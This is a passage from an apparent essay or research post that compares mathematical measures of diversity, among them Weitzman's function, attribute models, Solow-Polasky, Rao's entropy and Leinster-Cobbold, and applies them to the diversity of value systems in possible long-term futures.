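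This objection has less force when there are many properties to combine. A distance based on chosen features and weights summarizes many agreements and disagreements in the single number that Weitzman's function requires. The weights can also vary with the purpose, so a distance that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Someone worried about war might give most weight to disputes over territory and conversion, while someone who wants to preserve many ideas of a good life might ignore those disputes.

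Asking people how similar two value systems are doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because people have to choose weights to answer. A distance also has to be the same in both directions, and people's similarity judgments sometimes aren't. Tversky found that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Researchers who use these judgments should ask in both directions and average the answers.

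### The judge's own values

People who choose the weights for comparing bags at an airport have no stake in which bags are similar, but people who choose them for value systems hold a value system themselves. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus held that people with different perspectives on justice disagree about which societies are similar, as well as which are just. D'Agostino (2018), in *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, quotes Gaus's challenge to John Rawls: if other reasonable perspectives lead to incompatible conceptions of justice, it is unclear in what sense anyone could have found the right principles for a well-ordered society. If a diversity score depends on who judges the similarities, one could likewise ask in what sense any score is the right one.

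Suppose two judges, a devout supporter of D and a secular supporter of A, each propose distances. The devout judge regards A, B and C as three forms of worldliness, so puts them 1 apart and D 10 from each. The secular judge thinks C and D are much alike, because both require people to obey rules regardless of who suffers, and puts them 3 apart. This judge has spent years arguing with supporters of B about whether a satisfied desire matters if nobody feels any better for it, and puts A and B 6 apart. The secular judge also puts A and B each at a distance of 8 from both C and D.

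The devout judge's distances give the locked-in future with A and D a score of 20 and the competitive future with A, B and C a score of 12. The secular judge's distances give them scores of 18 and 24. Both judges may be sincere, because people tend to notice fine distinctions among views close to their own and to lump distant ones together.

MacAskill accepts a role for values more openly in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He proposes that the value of a world depends partly on how varied its good experiences are, so he needs distances between types of experience. He allows that these distances may be "axiological notions", which are part of the theory of what makes outcomes good and needn't describe any independent fact. Our considered moral judgments would then determine which variety is "worth having".

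Using these distances to compare futures looks circular. If our values determine the distances, the distances determine the diversity score, and we use the score to judge which future is better, then the result may only restate our own opinions as a number.

I don't think all circularity of this kind is vicious. An economist can ask people about simple gambles, infer how much they dislike risk, and use the result to advise them about a complicated pension. The advice depends on their preferences but can still surprise them. Likewise, someone could judge the distances between a dozen value systems one pair at a time, without knowing what those distances imply about the diversity of sets of eight. The circularity becomes vicious if the judge sees the scores and then adjusts the distances until the future they favor scores highest.

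MacAskill's theory assumes that experiences barely worth having cover only a small part of the space of possible experiences. This helps the theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a large population of excellent lives. MacAskill defends the assumption partly on the grounds that this conclusion seems repugnant. That is a legitimate way to make one's moral judgments consistent, but it gives no independent reason to reject the conclusion.

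MacAskill also offers a defense that relies on an independent notion of similarity. He argues that a creative insight or an appreciation of the sublime can't be barely worth having in the way a bike ride can, so barely good experiences are less varied than better ones. Someone who doesn't find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant could accept this argument. Arguments like this would be especially useful for defending distances between value systems, because they could persuade people who disagree about which future is better.

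To agree on distances, judges with different values need to agree about which disagreements are important, but not about who is right. A supporter of A and a supporter of D could both say that the most important question dividing them is whether a sacred order exists. They would then both place A and D far apart, even though each thinks the other's answer is a terrible mistake.

### Do critics owe a better distance?

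Weitzman anticipated that people would object to using genetic distances for cranes. He replied that "in fairness they are obliged to propose some better distance measure", which the rest of the analysis could then use. He thought criticizing a set of distances in the abstract wasn't constructive.

This reply is stronger for cranes than for value systems. Weitzman already had genetic distances from laboratory measurements. He noted that evolutionary trees based on genetic distances usually agree fairly well with trees based on physical and behavioral traits, so using a critic's alternative distances might not change the results much. Two species also diverged at a particular time, and new evidence can show that an estimate of that time was wrong.

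Value systems have no standard distance measurements for a critic to improve on. Different kinds of distance can give very different results, and no shared history settles which one is right. Someone who stipulates that A and D are 10 apart has at least as much duty to justify that number as a critic has to propose an alternative. If the critic's complaint is that many distances are equally reasonable, proposing another would only strengthen it.

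But Weitzman's reply still works against someone who rejects all distances. Such a critic could no longer say that pleasure and satisfied preferences are more alike than pleasure and a sacred order, or that a world divided between A and D has more varied values than one divided between A and B. Few people would give up both claims, as simply counting value systems would require. For value systems, it is fairer to ask critics which distances they would find reasonable.

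### Looking for agreement

If several distances are reasonable, we can calculate diversity scores with each and call one future more diverse than another only if it scores higher with every distance. Here are the scores for four sets of value systems, using the original distances and the three alternatives from this section.

| Distances | A and B | A and D | A, B and C | A, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
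| Original | 12 | 20 | 18 | 26 |
| Without futures 5 and 6 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Devout judge | 11 | 20 | 12 | 21 |
| Secular judge | 16 | 18 | 24 | 21 |

Under all four sets of distances, A and D are more diverse than A and B, and adding C to A and D raises diversity by 1 to 6 points. But only two of the four make A and D more diverse than A, B and C, so on this evidence we shouldn't call either future more diverse. Every set except the secular judge's makes A, C and D more diverse than A, B and C. To claim this without qualification, one would have to explain why the secular judge's distances are unreasonable.

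MacAskill describes a similar rule, which he attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord, for comparing worlds with infinitely many lives. These comparisons depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice, and the rule accepts only those that come out the same for every choice. MacAskill objects that it leaves a great many comparisons undecided. The same would happen with value systems if we admitted every mathematically possible distance. Apart from comparisons involving a single value system, the only claims left would be that a set is at least as diverse as any smaller set it contains.

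So some distances must be excluded, and that takes judgment. It is often easier to agree that a distance is unreasonable than to agree on the best one. For example, most people would reject a distance that puts A closer to D than to B, or one that relies on a list of outcomes nobody cares about. Analysts should decide which distances to exclude before calculating any scores. Otherwise they will be tempted to call a distance unreasonable only when it favors a future they don't prefer.

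Averaging the distances would give an answer for every comparison, but it would hide the disagreement and depend on the scale each judge used. If the secular judge used a scale with numbers ten times as large, that judge's opinions would dominate the average. Requiring agreement avoids this problem, because multiplying all of a judge's distances by ten doesn't change which set scores higher.

Weitzman's crane study has a simpler example of this kind of check. His calculation needed a discount rate, which sets how much less a crane's survival counts the later it occurs. He used 2.5 percent a year, but also tried rates from 1 to 5 percent, which changed some of the numbers but made no substantial difference to the overall picture. For value systems, it would be sensible to ask supporters of A, B, C and D to propose one set of distances each before they know which futures the analyst will compare.

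## Combining distances when value systems do not form a tree

Distances between value systems are unlikely to fit a tree, however people choose to measure them. Weitzman's function still gives a score when the distances don't fit one, but it can count the same commitment twice.

Distances fit a tree when shared features are nested, meaning that for any two features, either everything with one also has the other, or nothing has both. This fails for whales in Nehring and Puppe's example, because whales are mammals like rhinoceroses and live in the ocean like sharks, and neither mammals nor ocean animals are a subset of the other. In *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies* (2003), they expect distances to be ultrametric only in exceptional cases in practice, even for genes.

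Value systems can fail to form a tree in more ways than species can. Traditions borrow from one another, as when Thomas Aquinas built much of his Christian ethics from Aristotle's. They also converge, since two civilizations that never met could both conclude that torture is always wrong. A commitment can also appear in systems with little else in common, and one such overlap is enough to break the tree. For example, C and D both forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, although C is based on concern for individuals and D on concern for a sacred order.

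### Diversity as a total of attributes

Nehring and Puppe start from attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight of zero or more, which represents its importance, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of all attributes that at least one member has:

v(S) = the sum of λ(K) over every attribute K that some member of S has.

Here K stands for the group of value systems with the attribute, and λ(K) is its weight.

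The branches of the tree for A, B, C and D are attributes in this sense. The table below gives a possible attribute for each branch. The last column gives a weight of 3 to the belief that C and D share and subtracts 3 from the weight of each system's own attribute to compensate.

| Who has it | What it could be | Weight in the tree | Weight with the shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | only feelings matter | 2 | 2 |
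| B | only satisfied desires matter | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | what counts is how well lives go in total | 4 | 4 |
| C | people have rights | 6 | 3 |
| A, B and C | individuals are what matters | 4 | 4 |
| D | the sacred order comes first | 10 | 7 |
| C and D | some acts are forbidden whatever follows | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **28** | **25** |

In both columns, the weights of each value system's attributes add up to 10, so the starting value now represents the total weight of one value system.

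The distance between C and D, which is the weight of what C has and D lacks, falls from 10 to 3 + 4 = 7. The other distances stay the same.

### Counting a commitment twice

With these weights, A, C and D together have every attribute except B's own, so they score 25 − 2 = 23. Weitzman's function gives them 26, because its best order starts with A (10), adds D (10) and then adds C, which is 6 away from A.

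The extra 3 points come from double-counting the belief that some acts are forbidden, which C and D share. A lacks this belief, so it accounts for 3 of the 10 points for adding D. The calculation then compares C only with A, its nearest relative, so the belief also accounts for 3 of C's 6 points, even though D already includes it.

These three systems also scored 26 before C and D had anything in common. Solow and Polasky (1994), in *Measuring biological diversity*, point out that Weitzman's function ignores the middle of three distances, so C and D could be anywhere from 6 to 10 apart without affecting the score. Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, gives a similar example. Two sets that differ in only one member both score 30, even though that member is farther from the rest in one set than in the other.

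This can change which value system an authority should protect. Suppose A and D are safe and the authority can protect one more. B would add 2 points. If the shared belief has a weight of 3, C would add 3 points under the attribute model and 6 under Weitzman's function, so C is the better choice under both. If the weight is 5, C is still the better choice under Weitzman's function, where it would add 5 points, but B is better under the attribute model, where C would add only 1.

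The figure of 23 was calculated from invented attributes, but no attributes could justify 26. A value system never adds more attribute weight than its distance from the nearest one already in the set, because the attributes they share add nothing. The total for any order of adding value systems is therefore an upper limit on attribute diversity. The order A, C, D gives 10 + 6 + 7 = 23, so every set of attributes that fits these distances gives 23 or less.

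### Submodularity and recovering the weights

The attribute model is submodular because a new member adds only the attributes that no existing member has. C adds 6 points to a world with only A, and 3 to a world with A and D. Under Weitzman's function, A adds 6 points to a world with only C but 9 to a world with C and D. This is the same kind of rise as on the line from L to R.

Submodularity makes it safer to evaluate value systems one at a time. If saving each value system on its own would cost more than the diversity it adds, so would saving several together. By a standard result in optimization, a planner who can keep a fixed number of value systems, and always adds whichever raises the score most, will get at least about 63 percent of the highest possible score.

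One can also work backward from the scores to the weights. With the shared belief at 3, losing C costs 3 points, losing D costs 7 and losing both costs 13. The 3 points left over after subtracting the separate losses are the weight of what only C and D share. The general formula is

λ(K) = the sum of (−1)^(k − s + 1) v(everything except S), over all groups S contained in K,

where k and s are the numbers of members in K and S. Two people who agree on the diversity of every set must therefore agree on every attribute's weight, even if neither has thought about attributes.

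The formula also tests whether a set of scores could come from attributes. Weitzman's scores for the altered distances fail this test because they imply that A, B and D share an attribute with a weight of −3. A negative weight would mean that the presence of a commitment lowers diversity, which has no sensible interpretation.

Submodularity alone doesn't guarantee nonnegative weights. Consider a rule that counts value systems but stops at two, so three different systems score two. A system never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, yet the formula gives a weight of −1 to what all three systems share. The attribute model needs a stronger condition called strong submodularity, which extends the requirement of diminishing additions from pairs of newcomers to groups of any size. *Submodular and strongly submodular functions and diversities* (Bryant and Tupper, 2026) sets out the known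 result that a function that gives the empty set zero is strongly submodular exactly when it is a total of attributes with nonnegative weights.

### When distances are enough

The distances determine the attribute score for some structures but not all. This is inconvenient because attributes are hard to list, while distances are comparatively easy to estimate.

The simplest case is a hierarchy, where the attributes are nested. Nehring and Puppe prove that Weitzman's function gives the same diversity score as the attribute model in this case.

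Another is a line, where the members can be ordered so that those with any given attribute form an unbroken run. Every hierarchy fits some line, but a line also allows runs that partly overlap. The altered example fits the order A, B, C, D, because A, B and C form one run and C and D form another. Diversity on a line is the starting value plus the distances between neighbors, which gives 10 + 2 + 6 + 7 = 25 for all four.

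The distances needn't add up along the line. A and D are 10 apart, although the steps between them total 15. This affects how much a compromise adds to diversity. When M was one unit from each of L and R, which were two units apart, it added nothing. But if distance is the square root of the gap, extremes 4 units apart have a distance of 2. A compromise midway between them is about 1.41 from each and adds 0.83, while one only a unit from an extreme adds 0.73. Nehring and Puppe call this a preference for even spacing, and it arises whenever equal increases in the gap add less and less to the distance.

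A line cannot represent three value systems if the two extremes share an attribute that the middle one lacks. L, which gives weight almost only to kin, and R, which gives equal weight to everyone, might both rule out bargaining over principles, while the purpose of M is to bargain. Each pair would then share an attribute that the third system lacks, which Nehring and Puppe call a cycle. In a longer cycle, each member shares with the next an attribute that no other member has, and the last shares one with the first in the same way.

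When traditions share attributes in a cycle, the distances between them do not determine the total weight of their attributes. Suppose three traditions each have attributes with a total weight of 10. In one case, every pair shares an attribute of weight 3 that the third tradition lacks, which leaves each tradition 4 points of its own. Counting each attribute once, the total is 3 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 21. In another case, all three share a single attribute of weight 3 and have 7 points each of their own, for a total of 24. All the distances are 7 in both cases. If each shared attribute in the first case weighed 2.5 instead, and each tradition's weight stayed at 10, all the distances would rise to 7.5, but the total would be 22.5, which is still less than in the second case.

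Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, prove that, apart from some technical conditions, distances suffice if and only if there are no cycles. The score is then the starting value plus the length of the shortest tree that connects the members. Livermore's procedure calculates this score, so his version of Weitzman's function is the right one for attributes without cycles.

Using that formula without checking for cycles would be risky. Suppose three value systems are 2 apart from one another, and a compromise is 1 away from each. The three score 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, but adding the compromise lowers the score to 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13. A planner trying to maximize this score would want to remove the compromise.

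### Independent yes-or-no commitments

Cycles are hard to avoid if value systems are combinations of independent commitments. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible systems, which can be pictured as the corners of a four-dimensional cube. Nehring and Puppe consider this kind of model, the hypercube, especially suitable for sociological diversity because people often classify one another by binary characteristics.

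They give an example with five corners of the cube, which we can read as five value systems.

| | Are some acts always forbidden? | Do animals matter in themselves? | Do the dead have claims on us? | Does equality matter in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | no | no | no | no |
| **F** | no | no | yes | yes |
| **G** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **H** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **J** | yes | no | no | yes |

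In a future that has E, F, G and H, any two value systems disagree on exactly two questions. The same is true of a future that has E, F, G and J, so every function of the distances gives both futures the same score. But the first future has someone on each side of every question, while nobody in the second thinks that animals matter in themselves. If each answer is an attribute with a weight of 1, the first future has all eight attributes and the second has seven.

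With a starting value of 4 for one system's four answers, Weitzman's function gives each future a diversity of 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10, which is more than the number of possible answers.

Counting a "no" as an attribute, as in the example, is a choice. Dowden describes three organisms, which we can again treat as value systems. The first cares about five things, the second cares about four of those and a sixth, and the third cares about only one thing, which the others also care about. If we count only what each cares about, the first and second have 6 distinct attributes between them, and the first and third have 5, even though the first and second seem much more alike. Counting indifference as an attribute as well gives 8 and 10, which seems better. A civilization devoted to a single end differs from one that pursues the same end among many, and a list of shared ends would not show that difference.

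### Solow and Polasky's effective number

Stephen Polasky and Andrew Solow proposed a measure that uses all the distances at once. It converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−θd), which is 1 for identical members and falls toward 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by θ. The similarities form a square matrix, and the diversity is the sum of the entries of its inverse.

For two members with similarity a, the table has 1s on the diagonal and a elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/(1 − a²) on the diagonal and −a/(1 − a²) elsewhere, so the sum is

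(2 − 2a)/(1 − a²) = 2/(1 + a).

With θ = 0.1, A and B have a similarity of about 0.82 and score 1.10. A and D have a similarity of about 0.37 and score 1.46. Solow and Polasky call this score an effective number of species. Two nearly identical members count as little more than one, and two unrelated members count as two.

The measure comes from an argument about future benefits. Suppose each species has the same small chance of containing a cure for some disease, close relatives of a species with the cure are more likely to have it too, and a second source of the cure adds no benefit. Solow and Polasky show that a set with a higher score has a higher guaranteed minimum chance of containing a cure. For value systems, the cure could be a moral insight that people later turn out to need. If each system had a 10 percent chance of containing it, Solow and Polasky's inequality would guarantee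 a chance of at least 11 percent for A and B together, and at least 14 percent for A and D.

This is a good reason to use the measure if we want diversity as insurance, but it is less relevant if we value diversity for its own sake.

The choice of θ can decide the result. These are the scores with the original distances.

| Value systems | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.10 | 1.46 |
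| A and D | 1.46 | 1.99 |
| A, B and C | 1.33 | 2.32 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.65 | 3.29 |

The locked-in future with A and D is more diverse than the competitive one with A, B and C if similarity fades slowly with distance, and less diverse if it fades fast. Solow and Polasky found the same reversal in data on plants. With θ = 0.1, three dissimilar plant groups scored 2.32 and nine similar ones scored 1.50, but with θ = 0.5 the scores were 3.00 and 3.66. At high values of θ, the measure is close to a simple count.

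The mathematician Tom Leinster arrived at the same quantity, called magnitude, from category theory. His paper *The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) describes it as the effective number of points in a space with distances, and *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls the match with Solow and Polasky's measure a historical surprise.

The connection to magnitude shows that Solow and Polasky were wrong to conjecture that their exponential version always lies between 1 and the number of members and never falls when distances rise. *Persistent Magnitude* (2019) notes that magnitude can be negative, can exceed the number of points, and can fail to exist for five or more points. For example, suppose five value systems form a group of three and a group of two, with a distance of 2 within each group and 1 between groups. Their effective number is about −2.7 at θ = 0.343 and about 36 at θ = 0.347. Raising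 θ to 0.4, which has the same effect as stretching every distance by 15 percent, lowers it to 1.8.

Negative and undefined scores can't occur with four members or fewer, with ultrametric distances, or when the members are points in ordinary space. *Comparative Analysis of Indicators for Multiobjective Diversity Optimization* (Pereverdieva, Ezendam and colleagues, 2024) collects these results and shows that the measure isn't submodular even for four points in a plane, though the violation in its example is only about 0.014.

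Emmerich (2026), in *Exact Dynamic Programming for Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset Selection on Lines and Staircases*, gives a detailed proof that the Solow-Polasky score of points on a line is 1 plus the sum of tanh(θg/2) over the gaps g between neighbors. Each gap's contribution rises quickly while the gap is small and levels off at 1, so on a line the measure is an attribute function that favors even spacing. The score is easy to calculate for any set, unlike Weitzman's, but *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) reports that finding the highest-scoring subset of a given size is NP-hard in general.

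### Orderings and impossibility results

Another approach is to state what a ranking of sets should satisfy and see which rankings remain. Bossert and colleagues do this for the total from their removal rule, which they believed equal to Weitzman diversity. They prove that, if there are enough possible items at suitable distances, three requirements single out the ranking by this total:

- A pair is more diverse than another pair if and only if its members are farther apart.
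- If two sets each gain a member that the rule would remove first, at the same distance from the rest, their ranking doesn't change.
- A set of three is exactly as diverse as a pair whose distance equals the largest distance among the three plus the smallest.

The double counting comes from the last requirement, link indifference. It makes A, C and D as diverse as a pair 16 apart, whatever the distance between C and D. Anyone who accepts the attribute model should reject this requirement.

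The result is only a ranking, which is enough to compare two definite futures. It doesn't give the sizes of the differences between futures, so one can't average it over uncertain futures.

In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), the philosopher Martin van Hees sets out to measure freedom of choice by the diversity of a person's options, and finds that several simple approaches fail. The first he considers uses only the largest distance between any two options. By this measure, people who may voice only the most extreme political opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also voice the moderate ones, and more than people who may voice any opinion except those at one extreme.

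His main results concern how much a newcomer adds to a set's diversity. Two requirements that seem natural can conflict. The first is that if two sets are equally diverse, a newcomer adds more to the one it is farther from. The second is that the more diverse of two sets stays more diverse when a newcomer joins both, provided the newcomer is at least as far from it as from the other set. Suppose four value systems lie at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member. The sets {1} and {4} are equally diverse. Adding 3 to each makes {1, 3} more diverse than {3, 4}, because 3 is farther from 1 than from 4. Since 2 is one unit from both of these sets, adding it makes {1, 2, 3} more diverse than {2, 3, 4}. But adding 2 first and then 3 makes {2, 3, 4} more diverse than {1, 2, 3} by the same reasoning, which is a contradiction.

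Van Hees derives similar contradictions from the distance to the farthest member, and from a mixture of the nearest and farthest distances. Averages and sums avoid these contradictions, but they can rank a near-copy above a clearly distinct system. With existing systems at 0 and 4, a newcomer at 2 has a total distance of 4, while a newcomer at −0.1, nearly a copy of the first system, has a total of 4.2. Requiring that a near-copy never add more than a clearly distinct system leads to another contradiction.

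The attribute model avoids this problem because a newcomer's contribution doesn't depend only on its distance to its nearest relative. Position 2 lies between positions 1 and 3, so those two may already have all of its attributes. It doesn't lie between 3 and 4, so it can add more to that pair, even though its nearest relative is equally close in both cases.

Dowden shows that another appealing requirement can't be met by a measure that ignores copies and satisfies a few other plausible requirements. The requirement is that, when a newcomer's distances to the existing members have a fixed total, the score should be higher the more equal those distances are. Adding many copies of one member changes which distances count as equal, but it can't change the score if the measure ignores copies.

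### Choosing a function and paying for it

The choice of function should depend on how the value systems share their commitments.

| Shared attributes | Suitable diversity function |
|---|---|
| Nested, as in a tree | Weitzman's, in any order |
| In unbroken runs along a line | Starting value plus distances between neighbors |
| Without cycles | Starting value plus the shortest connecting tree |
| Crosscutting, but possible to list | Total weight of the attributes |
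| Unknown | A range calculated from the distances |

For the last case, the shortest connecting tree gives an upper limit on attribute diversity, and the inequality that Solow and Polasky used gives a lower one. For A, C and D with the shared belief, the limits are 23 and about 21.2. For the two futures built from E, F, G, H and J, they are 10 and 6.4, a range too wide to help much. If diversity matters mainly as insurance, Solow and Polasky's measure is a reasonable alternative, but one should try several values of θ and check that the scores behave sensibly. Someone who cares about how spread out value systems are, and doesn't think of them as bundles of commitments, can still use Weitzman's function outside trees.

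The attribute model seems to me the best of these for values, because it can represent commitments that cut across traditions. Its drawback is the number of weights to justify. Any group of value systems could share an attribute, so n systems can require up to 2ⁿ − 1 weights.

| | 4 systems | 12 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 6 | 66 |
| Attributes in a tree, at most | 7 | 23 |
| Attributes on a line, at most | 10 | 78 |
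| All possible attributes | 15 | 4,095 |

4,095 weights are too many to justify one by one. Nehring and Puppe recommend ruling out whole patterns of attributes, as the tree and the line do, because excluding attributes one at a time is hard to interpret. For yes-or-no questions, they suggest allowing only attributes defined by particular answers to some of the questions. Ten questions give 59,049 such attributes. If the questions are also independent, 30 numbers determine all the weights.

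A more direct method is to list the commitments that seem important, perhaps 30, give each a weight, and give every other attribute a weight of zero. For a dozen value systems, that means 30 weights and 360 judgments about which systems hold which commitments. The list, like a distance, will depend on how its makers describe the value systems. The devout and the secular judge would still disagree about the weights, but they could argue about one commitment at a time.

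## Taking account of how much each value system controls

Weitzman diversity depends only on which value systems a future contains. A and D together score 20 whether D governs half the future or 1 percent of it. An authority could give A 99.7 percent of the future, split the rest among B, C and D, and still score 28, the same as if each governed a quarter. The attribute model and Solow and Polasky's effective number do not account for shares either.

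### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) divides diversity into three components: variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly the total is divided among them) and disparity (how different the types are). Counting value systems measures only variety. Weitzman's function combines variety with disparity but leaves out balance.

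Stirling gives the example of an electricity supply that gets 90 percent of its power from one of three very different sources. We might reasonably call it less diverse than a supply that draws equally on three more similar sources.

Baum and Owe also mention definitions under which more balance lowers diversity, because groups of equal size are less varied in size. A world with one empire, a few nations and a hundred hermitages has a variety of sizes that a world of equal blocs lacks, but someone asking about values can ignore differences in size.

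Combining the components is the harder problem, and Stirling doubts that any single index could do it in a uniquely robust way. *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) measures each component separately on a scale from 0 to 1 before recombining them.

### The average distance between two random people

The best-known measure that uses both distances and shares is quadratic entropy, which the statistician C. R. Rao published in 1982. It is the expected distance between two people drawn at random from the whole population:

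Q = the sum of p_i p_j d(i, j) over all i and j,

where p_i is the share of value system i. The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. Stirling's own formula includes each pair once, so it gives half of Rao's figure.

If A and D have equal shares, two random people hold different value systems half the time, so Q is 5. If the shares are 99 to 1, two random people differ only about 2 percent of the time, and Q is about 0.2. A competitive future with equal shares of A, B and C scores about 3.1. The locked-in future with A and D is therefore more diverse only if the smaller of its two value systems has a share of at least about 19 percent.

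Rao's measure, Q, has the odd property that it can fall when more people adopt a compromise between two other value systems. Suppose L, M and R lie on a line, with M between L and R and one unit from each. With equal shares, Q is about 0.89. If everyone at M moves to the ends, half to L and half to R, Q rises to 1. In general, if M has share m and L and R split the rest equally, Q is 1 − m².

One of Stirling's requirements is that, for given types and distances, a more even division should score higher. He holds that his formula meets this requirement. It does if all the distances are equal, but not in this case, since giving M a tenth scores higher than giving it a third. That result is reasonable for measuring how polarized a society is, but poor if M has commitments of its own that would disappear with it.

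Tests on text give another reason for caution. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying one component at a time: the number of categories, their evenness or their separation. No measure responded to just one component. The average distance between items, which is Rao's measure with every item weighted equally, was less reliable than several alternatives at putting the collections in the right order. Its correlation with the right order was about half as high on sentences from Wikipedia as on simulated data. The results depended on which language model turned the sentences into points, and sentences aren't value systems, but an average distance can evidently miss an increase in the number of types.

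### An effective number of value systems

*Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) places Rao's measure in a larger family of measures. It starts from similarities between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). In the four-system example, converting each distance d to a similarity of 1 − d/10 gives A and B a similarity of 0.8, C a similarity of 0.4 to both, and D a similarity of 0 to the others.

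The "ordinariness" of value system i is the expected similarity between one of its holders and a random person:

(Zp)_i = the sum of Z_ij p_j over all j,

where Z_ij is the similarity between i and j. Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness:

N_q = [the sum of p_i (Zp)_i^(q − 1) over every i present]^(1/(1 − q)).

The number q, called the order, sets the kind of average. Rare types count most at q = 0, and common types count more as q rises. The formula is undefined at q = 1, so one uses its limit there. At q = 2, diversity is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two random people. With the similarities above, that equals 1/(1 − Q/10), so it ranks futures exactly as Rao's measure does.

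Like Solow and Polasky's score, the result is an effective number, so two completely dissimilar value systems with equal shares count as two. At q = 2, equal shares of A and D score 2, equal shares of A and B score about 1.11, and A and D split 99 to 1 score about 1.02.

At q = 0, some small groups raise the score much more than others. A and D score 2 even at 99 to 1, but if C has 1 percent of a world that otherwise belongs to A, the score is only 1.02. C counts as quite ordinary by this definition because its few adherents live among a vast number of people whose values are 40 percent similar to theirs.

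A related family avoids this. Leinster and Cobbold describe a measure by Anne Chao, Chun-Huo Chiu and Lou Jost that assigns shares to the branches of a tree. A branch's share is the combined share of all the value systems that descend from it. For a tree of height 10, the formula is

N_q = [the sum of (L_b/10) p_b^q over all branches b]^(1/(1 − q)),

where L_b is the length of branch b and p_b is its share. At q = 0 the shares drop out, leaving the length of the tree divided by 10, which is a tenth of the Weitzman diversity. At q = 2 the formula gives the same result as Leinster and Cobbold's. Raising q from 0 to 2 therefore takes us from Weitzman's ranking to Rao's.

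| Value systems and shares | Weitzman diversity | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, equal | 12 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| A, B and C, equal | 18 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| A and D, equal | 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A 99%, D 1% | 20 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| All four, equal | 28 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.22 |
| A 99.7%, the others 0.1% each | 28 | 2.80 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting diversity against q instead of choosing one value of q. If one future's curve is higher everywhere, that future is more diverse however much weight rare types get. But the curves often cross. Between 1996 and 2005, a Caribbean coral reef lost three species but became more even, so whether its diversity fell depends on q. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, the curves cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs.

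In the table, the future where D has 1 percent starts above the one where A, B and C have equal shares, but the curves cross before q reaches 0.1. The future with the tiny sacred order is more diverse only if shares get almost no weight.

Similarities can matter as much as shares. In one of Leinster and Cobbold's examples, the butterflies in a rainforest canopy are at least as diverse as those nearer the ground at every q if all species count as completely different. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. If any two species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the butterflies nearer the ground are more diverse for every q above about 1.

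Machine-learning researchers use a related measure. *The Vendi Score* (2022) calculates an effective number from the similarities between individual items. It divides the similarity matrix by the number of items, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. It needs no list of types or shares, because a common value system appears more often in the sample. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions for other orders. Equal numbers of A and B have a Vendi Score of about 1.38, which differs from their value under Leinster and Cobbold's measure, so the two aren't interchangeable.

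### The most diverse shares

In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) ask which shares make a fixed list of types as diverse as possible. They prove that, for Leinster and Cobbold's formula with symmetric similarities, at least one set of shares maximizes diversity for all values of q at once, and that the maximum is the same for each q.

These shares usually aren't equal. In Leinster and Meckes's example of a pond with one newt species and two similar frog species, the best division is 47.8 percent newts and 26.1 percent for each frog species. For the four value systems, the best division is about 40 percent for D, 27 percent for C and 16 percent each for A and B, which gives an effective number of 2.49. A and B get less because they partly duplicate each other.

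When the similarities fit a tree, Solow and Polasky's effective number equals the highest diversity that any shares of control could give. It therefore measures the diversity that a set of value systems could have, which may be higher than its diversity under the actual shares.

The shares that maximize diversity sometimes give a type nothing. Leinster and Meckes defend this with the example of a forest containing one oak species and ten pine species, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species, as common as the rest, makes pines more dominant, so it seems reasonable to say that diversity falls and that removing the species would raise it again.

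The argument is sound but incomplete. Diversity rises because less ordinary trees take the pine's space, and a forester could free some of that space by thinning the pines without wiping any of them out. When the similarities fit a hierarchical tree, the shares that maximize diversity always keep every member. On the line from L to R, whether M keeps a share depends on how we turn distances into similarities. The formula 1 − d/10 gives M no share, while exp(−d) gives it about 24 percent. Nobody should decide whether a compromise deserves a place in the future by picking a conversion formula for convenience.

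### Different goals for a planner

Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2019) compare Weitzman's and Rao's indices as goals for conservation. In their comparison, both indices use survival probabilities and the dissimilarities between species but combine them differently. A manager's choice of index can therefore change which species to protect.

The same conflict arises with shares. Suppose A has 90 percent of the future and D has 10 percent. An authority can either transfer another 10 percent from A to D or use 1 percent of A's share to found an enclave for C.

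| | Weitzman diversity | Rao's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 1.8 |
| Transfer 10% from A to D | 20 | 3.2 |
| Found an enclave for C | 26 | 1.9 |

Someone maximizing Weitzman diversity would found the enclave and have no reason to make the transfer, whereas someone maximizing Rao's measure would make the transfer. Founding the enclave would raise Rao's measure very little, even though it adds a value system at a distance of 6 from its nearest relative.

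### Shares of what?

Leinster and Meckes let ecologists measure abundance by whatever seems relevant, such as the number of individuals, their total mass or the ground they cover. The abundance of a value system could be measured in, for example, people, minds, resources or decision power, and these measures can give very different results.

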